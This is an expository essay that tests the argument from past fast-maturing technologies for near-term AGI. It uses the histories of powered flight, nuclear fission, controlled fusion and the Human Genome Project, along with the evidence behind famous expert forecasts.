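# How quickly technologies mature, and what that says about when AGI will arrive

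## The argument from fast-maturing technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. Forecasts of its arrival run from a few years to more than a century, and nobody has a track record at making them, because the event has no precedent. Some writers therefore look to the history of other technologies. Powered flight, nuclear fission, DNA sequencing and solar power each advanced faster at some stage than many of the people working on them expected. If such surprises are common, AGI may also come sooner than today's experts think.

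The argument has two forms. The first is the argument from surprise. Experts have called technologies impossible or distant shortly before they appeared, so expert confidence that AGI is far off should count for little. The second is the argument from exponential growth. When progress depends on something that keeps doubling, most of the visible progress comes at the end, so a project can look hopeless a few years before it is complete.

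### The argument from surprise

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until a clear sign showed that AGI was near. He argued that no such sign would come, partly by citing past failures to foresee new technologies. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. The physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi dismissed or doubted nuclear energy not long before Fermi himself built a reactor. Toby Ord uses the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both writers, quotes Ord's conclusion that denials by eminent scientists are grounds for scepticism about a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it".

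Yudkowsky also explains why experts would go wrong in this way. Someone who says "fifty years" mostly means that he doesn't see how to solve the problem, and that feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The date depends on what the best-informed people in the leading project know, but most experts judge from average knowledge. They also judge by how hard the work is with this year's tools. Yudkowsky's rough estimate for machine learning, which he checked only by asking around on Twitter, was that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years before.

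Yudkowsky once tested this on a conference panel that had been agreeing that AGI was very distant. He asked the panellists to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. Their examples were a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best recent score had been in the fifties or sixties. A result of about 70% appeared soon afterwards, so the Winograd prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a smaller margin.

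If Yudkowsky is right, experts say "decades away" as readily when a technology is two years off as when it is fifty years off. Hearing them say it then doesn't help a listener tell which is the case. The listener should go back to whatever they believed before, which is not in itself a reason to expect an earlier date. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. He notes that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago, and he suspects that the best forecasters said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along. The argument from surprise widens the range of dates a forecast should cover, but it shortens the forecast only for someone whose long timeline rested on the experts' confidence.

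Experts have also been too optimistic. In an 1809 letter reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, George Cayley, the English pioneer of aeronautics, wrote that he felt "perfectly confident" that flying would soon serve ordinary travellers, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. Powered flight took another 94 years. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recalled that between 1885 and 1900 people had for a time held high hopes that the age of flying had come. Anyone who collected only quotations like these would conclude that experts are too optimistic.

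### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Writers on this subject rely heavily on the Wright remark, but the evidence for it is thinner than the retellings suggest. The usual source is a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and joked that being so wrong had put him off making predictions ever since. The evidence is therefore a self-deprecating story that a successful inventor told at a celebration, seven years after the event. *Failures in technology forecasting?* lists some ways the story could mislead: Wright may have made it up, he may have remembered the remark as more striking than it was, or he may have said the words in frustration without meaning them as a forecast. A commenter fairly replied that these are speculations, not evidence against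 the story.

Other versions of the prediction conflict with each other. In a written recollection that Flying magazine dates to a decade after the event, Wilbur said he had predicted that men would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years". *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page on the 1901 glider trials, compares the two versions and likens the growing number of years to a fisherman's tale.

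All three versions come from memory. Wilbur did write to the engineer Octave Chanute at the time (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), on 22 August 1901, the day he got home. He reported that the last week had brought little, that the glider's behaviour in turns had upset the brothers' theories, and that a return in October was "very doubtful". So the discouragement was real, but the figure of fifty years is unreliable. The episode still supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that the man closest to the solution could not tell that he was close. It is much weaker support for any general claim about the forecasts that experts publish.

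A better-documented misjudgement dates from December 1903. After a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, crashed into the Potomac River for the second time, the *New York Times* urged him to give up and spend his talents elsewhere. The newspaper's editors were not experts in aeronautics. The Wrights flew nine days after that crash, according to American Heritage's *The First To Fly*.

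### Where the clock starts and stops

Flight is hard to use as a measure of how fast technologies mature, because "it took two years" and "it took a century" are both defensible. It helps to divide a technology's history into stages. In the exploratory stage, nobody knows which approach will work, or whether any will. A proof of concept is the first working demonstration, at any scale and cost. Maturity is reliable, routine use outside the laboratory. Where figures on use exist, maturity can be marked as the point when use first reaches 20% of its peak.

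For flight, the exploratory stage covers at least the nineteenth century. One possible starting point is Cayley, and another is Otto Lilienthal, who made about two thousand glides near Berlin between 1891 and 1896, some of them close to a thousand feet long. He steered by shifting his weight, which could not right the glider if a gust tipped it too far, and he died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights solved that problem by twisting the wings, so that the low side gained lift while the high side lost it. But their gliders of 1900 and 1901 still produced less lift than the published tables predicted. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they felt almost ready to give up when Chanute invited Wilbur to lecture to a society of engineers, which led him to go back over all their work as he prepared. Later in 1901 they made their own measurements of lift in a wind tunnel.

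The proof of concept came on 17 December 1903, when the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest of 852 feet. It is much harder to date when the airplane matured. The 1903 machine could not turn and tended to dive into the sand. By October 1905 the Wrights had one that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour, as another American Heritage article recounts, and then they stopped flying until 1908. That summer Wilbur flew in France before crowds of thousands, according to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. One visitor, whose account appears in *Wilbur Wright*, had doubted the flights until he went to Le Mans to see for himself that August, almost five years after the first flight. The first scheduled airline carried passengers across Tampa Bay in Florida in 1914, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic followed in 1919.

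The table gives the number of years between each possible start and each possible stop.

| Clock starts | First powered flight, 1903 | Public flights, 1908 | Scheduled airline, 1914 | Atlantic crossing, 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's letter, 1809 | 94 | 99 | 105 | 110 |
| Lilienthal's first glides, 1891 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| The Wrights' wind tunnel, 1901 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 18 |

If maturity means 20% of peak use, even the last column puts it too early. Air travel kept growing for the rest of the century, so it didn't reach 20% of its peak until decades after 1919.

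People who cite flight as a fast case usually mean the bottom left corner of the table. That short period could be identified only in hindsight, because in 1901 nobody, not even Wilbur Wright, knew that the wind tunnel marked the start of the last two years. The same difficulty affects AGI. Researchers have pursued machine intelligence since the 1950s, so AGI is already a slow case when measured from that start. Forecasters disagree about whether the methods of the past decade correspond to Lilienthal's gliders or to the wind tunnel, and the history of flight cannot settle that disagreement.

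### The argument from exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double.

If a task is 1% complete and the completed share doubles every year, the share will reach 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64% in successive years and pass 100% during the seventh. In general, finishing a task from a completed share *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) doublings. For *p* = 0.01 that is 6.64 doublings, or 6.64 years here. A linear extrapolation from the past year, in which the share rose from 0.5% to 1%, would instead give 198 years for the remaining 99 percentage points.

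The result barely depends on exactly how far along the task is. If the starting share were 0.1% instead of 1%, the task would need only 3.3 more doublings. An error in the doubling time matters far more, because the estimated time to completion is proportional to it. One year before completion, the task is still only half done.

Flight gives a rough real instance. In half an hour at 30 miles an hour, the top speed that Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives for the first Wright machine, an aircraft covers 15 miles. The Atlantic crossing needed about 1,600. So in October 1905 the Wrights could fly roughly 1% of the way. A straight line through their progress since December 1903 would have put the crossing about two centuries off. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made it fourteen years later, which works out at one doubling of range every two years or so. (These are two points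 on a curve, and hindsight picked the finish line.)

Grace is interested in why the crossing looked so abrupt. Aircraft had been gaining in speed as well as range, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly all the way across. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Atlantic record therefore shows ships improving slowly for eighty years and then a leap, which anyone following the progress of aircraft could have anticipated.

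The calculation, though, assumes that the endpoint is known and that progress speeds up as effort grows. Unlike the width of the Atlantic, the endpoint for AGI is unknown, and Yudkowsky himself writes that it is hard to guess how many further insights AGI needs. The growing input for AI is mainly computing power, and more of it does not necessarily bring proportionally more progress. If each yearly doubling of the input adds only one percentage point, progress is linear, and the task that is 1% complete takes another 99 years instead of seven. The doubling also has to continue until the task is done. If money or materials run out after four doublings, the task stalls at 16%. Finding out which of these cases applies to a technology requires evidence about that technology, not just the exponential formula.

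### Which event a forecast is about

AGI forecasts also differ in how they define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and its authors checked, collects eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its abilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI on ten domains of human cognition, which put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. This score may not be the percentage the exponential calculation needs, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

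The wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. An earlier survey of 352 researchers, which Yudkowsky discusses, found a similar gap, with 44 years for all tasks and 121 for all occupations. This is odd, since an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date includes economic deployment, but the question Yudkowsky quotes is only about whether machines "could be built" to do each job.

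He takes the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model behind their numbers. Commenters on his essay offered a more charitable explanation based on the order of the questions. The people asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then when a job they expected to be automated especially late would be, and finally when all occupations would be. Once they had given a late date for one job, they had to give an even later date for all of them. This may explain much of the 77-year gap.

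Even with an agreed definition, "AGI arrives" can mean three different things: a system has shown the capability at least once, the capability is reliable enough that people can depend on it without checking, or it is in wide use. The Wrights flew a powered aircraft in 1903 and could fairly claim some reliability by 1905, but most people did not board an aircraft until long afterwards. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish capability, deployment and effects on society. They point out that a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

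The delay between the first event and the last varies a great deal. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software spreads quickly because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. Spreading quickly does little to make it reliable, though. A system that completes a job half the time has shown the capability, but its users still have to check every result.

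## Nuclear fission, and why fusion did not follow

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium, into two lighter ones. It releases tens of millions of times as much energy per atom as burning coal. Nobody knew it happened until December 1938. Four years later a reactor was running in Chicago, and in July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. Nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join, also releases energy and powers the sun. Many physicists who had worked on fission turned to controlled fusion in the 1950s, and some expected it to yield usable power within about twenty years, but seventy years later there is still no fusion power station.

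### From "moonshine" to the first reactor

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford was the leading authority on the atomic nucleus. Physicists could already turn one element into another by firing particles at it, but most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. On 11 September Rutherford reviewed this work at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine".

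Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. In *England 1933*, a transcript of his recollections, he says he saw a way round the problem soon afterwards, while crossing a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on in a chain reaction.

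Szilard didn't know whether any such element existed. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise the £2,000 he thought it would cost. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work.

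That same week, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium they had bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Szilard heard the news in January, and on the 26th he telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his withdrawal. (The dates come from the notes to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.)

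A chain reaction was possible only if uranium also released neutrons when it split. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium as a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn used it to look for these neutrons at Columbia University in New York, and found them in one afternoon. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same result later that month.

Finding a workable arrangement took longer. Neutrons split uranium more readily when they move slowly, so the uranium has to sit in a material that slows them without absorbing too many. Szilard, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just moved to Columbia, first tried water. They thought it would work until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that it absorbed too many neutrons. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite might work. By June 1940 the Columbia group had settled on lumps of uranium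 spaced at regular intervals through a stack, or "pile", of graphite, according to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the US government published in August 1945. The reactor's exploratory stage had lasted about eighteen months from the discovery of fission.

Natural uranium would not work in a bomb because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In a memorandum of March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham, calculated that about a pound (half a kilogram) of almost pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, would be enough for an explosive chain reaction. Their estimate was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. But the memorandum persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously, and the British findings later helped to persuade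 the Americans.

Fermi's group started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. A small Soviet station at Obninsk began producing electricity in 1954, and a larger British one at Calder Hall followed in 1956. World output of nuclear electricity passed 20% of its peak only in the late 1970s, about forty years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission. Fission therefore reached a proof of concept and a bomb quickly, but took a typical amount of time to mature as a source of power.

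### How a chain reaction grows

Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each free neutron goes on to produce. Some neutrons escape, the graphite or impurities absorb others, and some split a nucleus and release more. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, *k* is 1.05. After *n* generations, *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*ⁿ.

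In a bomb *k* can be close to 2, so each generation roughly doubles the last. The physicist Edward Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, counted a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and log₂ of that number is 81. So about 80 doublings are enough to reach every nucleus, which takes less than a millionth of a second. Ten doublings before the end, only about one nucleus in a thousand has split. (A real bomb blows itself apart before the reaction can finish.)

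When *k* is below 1, the same formula describes a reaction that dies out. In a pile with a *k* of 0.87, each neutron fed in leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 8, neutrons. At 0.98 the total is 50, and at 1 it has no limit. The piles at 0.87 and 0.98 produce no useful energy, so someone who judged them by their power output would call both failures.

A reactor runs just above this threshold. At a *k* of 1.0006, the value in the first reactor, the number of neutrons takes more than a thousand generations to double. About 1% of neutrons also emerge late, some by as much as a minute. That delay slows the reaction enough for people to control it by hand.

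### What the insiders could measure

Fermi's group could find out whether a reactor would work without building a whole one. They put a neutron source at the bottom of a small pile, measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height, and calculated what *k* would be for an infinitely large pile. Smyth gives the results.

| Date | Material tested | *k* for an infinitely large pile |
|---|---|---|
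| Autumn 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with less than 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
| Late 1942 | Oxide and metal for the first reactor | 1.03 to 1.07 |

Between the first two measurements, *k* rose by 0.11 in about seven months, leaving it 0.02 short of 1. A straight line through those two points would have crossed 1 a little over a month later, and the group measured a value above 1 that July. Before the July measurement, Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, had predicted a value between 1.04 and 1.05 for pure materials with the air pumped out.

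Most of the gain came from purer materials. At the end of 1941, only a few grams of pure uranium metal existed. By November 1942 the Chicago group had about six tons, and one supplier's price had fallen from about $1,000 a pound to $22.

A rising *k*, however, did not guarantee that it would exceed 1. In the autumn of 1941 everyone agreed that purer materials would help, but in Smyth's words "None could say with certainty that it could be made greater than one." Purification can only remove unwanted absorbers, so the uranium and graphite themselves set a ceiling on *k*. For natural uranium in ordinary water, the combination Fermi had tried first, that ceiling is just below 1. A team that purified those materials would have seen *k* rise but never reach 1. The physicists could trust the trend in graphite because they also had a theory. Smyth writes that by the end of 1941 they understood the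 slow chain reaction almost completely, and only the exact constants and the engineering remained uncertain.

The group could even predict the day the reactor would sustain a reaction. As the Chicago reactor rose layer by layer, they left a piece of indium foil at its centre each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. From these readings they plotted a line that would fall to zero at the layer where the reaction would sustain itself. Smyth records that the reactor reached this point at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, so the insiders erred on the side of pessimism. On 2 December it ran for 28 minutes at a power of about half a watt, according to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, but almost nobody outside the project knew it existed.

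### What the speed cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. Grace, who counts the bomb as a sharp break in the trend of explosive power, puts the cost at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. At its peak the project employed roughly 130,000 people. Until 1941 the work had very little funding. The US Navy turned down Szilard's request for money in 1939, and the Chicago group's first contract, which covered the first seven months of 1941, was for $9,500.

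Much of the later money paid for trying several methods in parallel. At the end of 1941 nobody knew how to make enough material for a bomb. One option was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is hard because the two are chemically almost identical. Physicists proposed using magnets, centrifuges, or porous barriers through which a uranium gas would be pushed. The other option was to make plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton suggested this to Szilard in a letter, and Szilard admits in *America 1938 through November 1940* that neither he nor Fermi had thought of it.

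When Smyth first asked his colleagues about magnetic separation, they told him that someone had looked into it and that it was impossible. By 6 December 1941, Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, was collecting a millionth of a gram of uranium-235 an hour, a rate at which a kilogram would have taken more than 100,000 years. The government still built full-scale plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium magnetically and through porous barriers, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. It used both the uranium-235 and the plutonium in bombs.

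The project also overlapped steps that would normally follow one another. The Chicago chemists planned how to extract plutonium before any reactor had worked, and engineers designed the Hanford plant while the research for it continued. Smyth writes that a large share of the results from 1943 and 1944 would probably never serve their original purpose. A peacetime company could hardly have justified working this way, and without the war the same physics would probably have taken years longer to produce anything.

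### Were the experts wrong?

Statements by Rutherford and Fermi appear in most retellings of the argument from surprise, including recent ones about AI such as "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future" from *If Anyone Builds It*. Both statements look different in context.

Rutherford's exact words are uncertain. In the more damaging version, which appears in his official biography and is reproduced in Szilard's papers, he says that "we are not likely ever" to control atomic energy in a commercially useful way. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of what physicists knew at the time. With that qualification, he was right, since nobody in 1933 knew of a reaction that multiplied neutrons. The qualification did not reach every reader. Two days after he spoke, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom*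 (1933) reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved hopes of harnessing atomic energy to be moonshine.

Rutherford knew that eminent scientists make mistakes. He began the same talk by recalling how Lord Kelvin had refused, in 1907, to accept the evidence that atoms could change. According to *Nature*'s summary, Rutherford also predicted that the neutron would become a very powerful tool for research, but he did not foresee what it could do.

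Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech, but Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* notes that the timing is disputed. (Szilard himself could only place the speech between August and October.) Aird also points out that the speech prompted the idea, so the prediction helped cause its own failure, which he finds less surprising than an independent discovery would have been. Finally, he suggests that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon, a possibility Ord also mentions.

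A commenter on Aird's post objected to the second point, arguing that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that dismissing the idea would inspire someone to pursue it, so the episode makes technology look even less predictable. If forecasts regularly backfired like this, expert denials would be worse than useless. Aird largely conceded. The commenter seems right that the connection doesn't make the forecast any better, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

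Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

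Aird argues that this may not have been a bad forecast. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so judging Fermi fairly would require a wide sample of his predictions. One commenter agreed that the 10% figure changes how the story looks. Another replied that such a badly worded forecast misleads listeners as much as a wrong one, and that even taking the forecast as 10%, Fermi lacked most of the information he needed. Aird accepted that most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%, but answered that asking for a number, as Rabi did, solves part of the problem.

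Fermi was also not predicting a date. He was guessing the result of an experiment that Szilard and Zinn carried out within weeks. Szilard's own explanation of the quarrel is that both men wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, and for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Someone who hears an expert call a risk remote may be hearing a view about how to behave more than an estimate. (The story rests on Szilard's memory, as Wilbur Wright's fifty years rests on Wright's.)

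The public's surprise in 1945 is weaker evidence than either remark. The possibility of a chain reaction was in the scientific journals by the spring of 1939. Physicists in the United States then agreed among themselves to hold back further findings, as Fermi recalled in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, and the army later enforced secrecy. Nobody told Harry Truman about the bomb until he became president. Aird adds that more people knew than the usual story suggests, because Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes. In 2020 he doubted that AI was comparable, since its leading laboratories worked fairly openly. A commenter answered that they might no longer do so by the time AGI was close.

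By the end, informed people were making good forecasts, using information that the outside world lacked. Smyth reports that by early 1942 most physicists who knew the problem thought a reactor could probably be built if the materials were pure enough.

Szilard's letter of 21 December 1938 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It shows that Szilard, who had thought about chain reactions longer than anyone, gave up on them in the same week that Hahn and Strassmann reported the result he needed. He had no measurement like *k* to guide him then, because he had not found an element to measure.

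### Controlled fusion since the 1950s

Uncontrolled fusion came quickly. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, less than two years after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the design. But the bomb uses a fission explosion to heat and compress its fuel, which a power station cannot do.

Early forecasts for controlled fusion were confident. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had produced neutrons that seemed to come from fusion in a hot gas. Their director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain of it. By May they had withdrawn the claim. The neutrons came from particles accelerated by instabilities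 in the gas, which as a whole was much too cool to produce them.

Cockcroft had been at Leicester in 1933, where he spoke after Rutherford about his own experiments on splitting atoms. He knew as much about nuclear physics as almost anyone alive. The claim he thought 90% likely was false and the one Fermi thought 10% likely was true, but a well-calibrated forecaster could have given either figure.

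Fusion researchers have had their own version of *k* since the 1950s. John Lawson, another Harwell scientist, worked out how dense and hot the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for fusion to produce more energy than the fuel loses. Researchers usually multiply these three quantities together to get the "triple product". Its best value doubled roughly every two years from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, then levelled off below what a power station needs. The best results from magnetic machines still date from the 1990s. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

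The next step was a much larger machine, ITER, an international project in southern France. It is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as goes into heating its fuel, but it will not generate electricity. When its members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to start up ten years later, in 2016. In 2024, ITER's management presented a schedule in which research was another ten years away, in 2034, and full operation with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, would begin in 2039.

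Lasers offer another approach. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target, and it came ten years later than the laboratory had planned. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

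Private companies promise to move faster. By mid-2025 they had raised nearly $10 billion, according to their industry association. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a compact magnetic machine near Boston and aims, in 2027, to get more energy out of the fuel than goes into heating it. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and in February 2026 it announced that its latest prototype had reached 150 million degrees. By then, no private company had reported a net energy gain.

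### What fission had

Neutrons can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, so Fermi's group could build a reactor by hand from bricks in a squash court. The nuclei in fusion fuel repel each other because they are positively charged. They fuse in useful numbers only above about 100 million degrees, and at that temperature they have to be confined by something other than a solid wall.

Crossing the threshold also helped fission more than breaking even helps fusion. Once *k* exceeded 1, a larger reactor with better cooling could produce almost any amount of power, and a reactor at Hanford was running at 250 million watts little more than two years after the half-watt trial in Chicago. A fusion machine that breaks even still has to produce many times more energy before it can run its own lasers or magnets. It also has to make its own tritium and withstand years of neutron bombardment.

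Money explains part of the difference. In 1976 American officials drew up several plans for fusion. The most generous led to a demonstration plant around 1990, the cheapest never led to one, and Congress provided less than most of the plans required. Fusion was also less urgent than the bomb had been for the Allies. But ITER alone will cost more than €20 billion, in the same range as the Manhattan Project, and it is still years from its first experiments. More money would probably have brought fusion forward, but not made it develop as quickly as fission.

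The largest difference may be how quickly the fission teams could learn. The *k* that they measured in a small pile held for a large one. The test pile of July 1942 was number nine, and by the time they finished the reactor that winter they had reached at least number 29. Hot fuel in a fusion machine develops new instabilities and new ways to lose heat as the machine grows, so each advance has tended to need a new machine that takes years to build. When Bhabha and Cockcroft made their forecasts, they knew how hot the fuel had to be but not how it would behave at that temperature, and the only way to find out was to build the machines.

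## DNA sequencing since the Human Genome Project

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, or letters (A, C, G and T), in a strand of DNA. One copy of the human genome has about three billion letters. The Human Genome Project, a public programme that ran from 1990 to 2003, read most of them for just under $3 billion. Its scientists could measure how much work remained by counting letters, as Fermi's group could by measuring *k*. By 2022 a large laboratory could read another person's genome for about $500, but medicine has changed far more slowly.

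### Why three billion letters looked out of reach

In 1977 the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published the method that the Human Genome Project later used. An enzyme copies a piece of DNA many times, letter by letter. A few altered letters in the mixture stop the copying wherever they happen to go in, which produces partial copies of every length. An electric current pulls these through a gel, where short copies move faster than long ones. In later versions of the method, each altered letter carries a dye, with a different colour for A, C, G and T, so the order in which the colours reach the end of the gel gives the sequence.

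A gel cannot separate long copies that differ by only one letter. Even in 1997, the best laboratories read only 700 to 800 letters at a time, according to JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government. Laboratories therefore had to break the genome into overlapping fragments, read them, and use the overlaps to fit them back together. Reading every letter six times, in fragments of 500 letters, takes 36 million reads. Much of the genome also consists of repeated sequences, and a fragment from one of these may fit in hundreds of places.

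In the mid-1980s the geneticist Sidney Kushner wrote to a magazine that researchers had needed considerable effort to read the DNA of viruses with about 49,000 letters. Nobody had finished sequencing the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about four million, and the human genome is some 60,000 times as long as those viral genomes. Kushner also doubted that the human sequence would be worth the money. He argued that a computer could pick out likely genes, but that their function would be guesswork without other experiments.

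Estimates of the cost of sequencing the human genome rose as experts looked more closely. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* traces them from a 1985 workshop, where the estimate was about $100 million over ten to twenty years. By the end of 1986, the estimated labour had grown from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. In 1988, the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, or about $1 per letter of DNA. In the same month as that recommendation, the biologist David Baltimore urged caution in part of a major speech, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*.

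### From 1% to a finished genome

The US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy (DOE) started the project in 1990, and laboratories in Britain, France, Japan and elsewhere joined in. In the early years they mostly mapped landmarks along the genome and worked on cheaper methods. They replaced the first five-year plan early, in 1993, because of what DOE's *Research Goals* calls "unexpected progress", but they had still read very little of the sequence itself.

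| Date | Share finished | Share finished or in draft |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 1.3% | – |
| November 1997 | 2.7% | – |
| October 1998 | 6% | – |
| Early 1999 | – | about 10% |
| June 2000 | – | over 90% |
| Early 2001 | about 33% | 94% |
| November 2001 | 55% | 97% |
| April 2003 | about 92% | – |

"Finished" sequence has fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps that the methods of the time could close. The two figures for 1997 come from JASON and use a looser standard, counting stretches of at least 10,000 letters. Francis Collins, who led the US side of the project, gave Maher the November 2001 figures, which appear in *A Flood in Genomics*.

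The biggest jump came in the fifteen months before June 2000, and new machines made it possible. They replaced slabs of gel, which technicians had to pour and load by hand, with thin tubes called capillaries that refilled automatically, so a laboratory could run the machines day and night. In May 1998 the company that made them joined the biologist Craig Venter in founding Celera, a private venture that planned to sequence the genome by 2001, four years before the public deadline. Celera would break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer, whereas the public project first divided it into large mapped pieces.

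Scientists on the public project replied that Celera would produce at best a rough draft full of holes, if its method worked at all (Smaglik, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*). Within months they announced plans for a working draft of their own and moved their final deadline from 2005 to 2003. In 1999 they moved the draft's target date from December 2001 to spring 2000 (Russo, *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*). The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

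More money also helped. The yearly US budget for the sequencing centres that Wetterstrand and LoTempio track rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002. The whole project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the planned $3 billion. Most of the money went on maps, new methods and the genomes of other species. The draft human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide, and finishing it another $150 million.

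Sequencing the human genome took 13 years by the project's own standard, but more than 30 if the end is a complete sequence. In October 2000, Discover's *The Emperor's New Genome?* quoted the genomicist David Schwartz as saying that 20 to 30% of the genome was hard to read with existing methods. The finished sequence of April 2003 covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2003), but about 8% of the genome, mostly repeats, was still missing. Another group of researchers filled those gaps in 2022, using machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time, and the Y chromosome followed in 2023.

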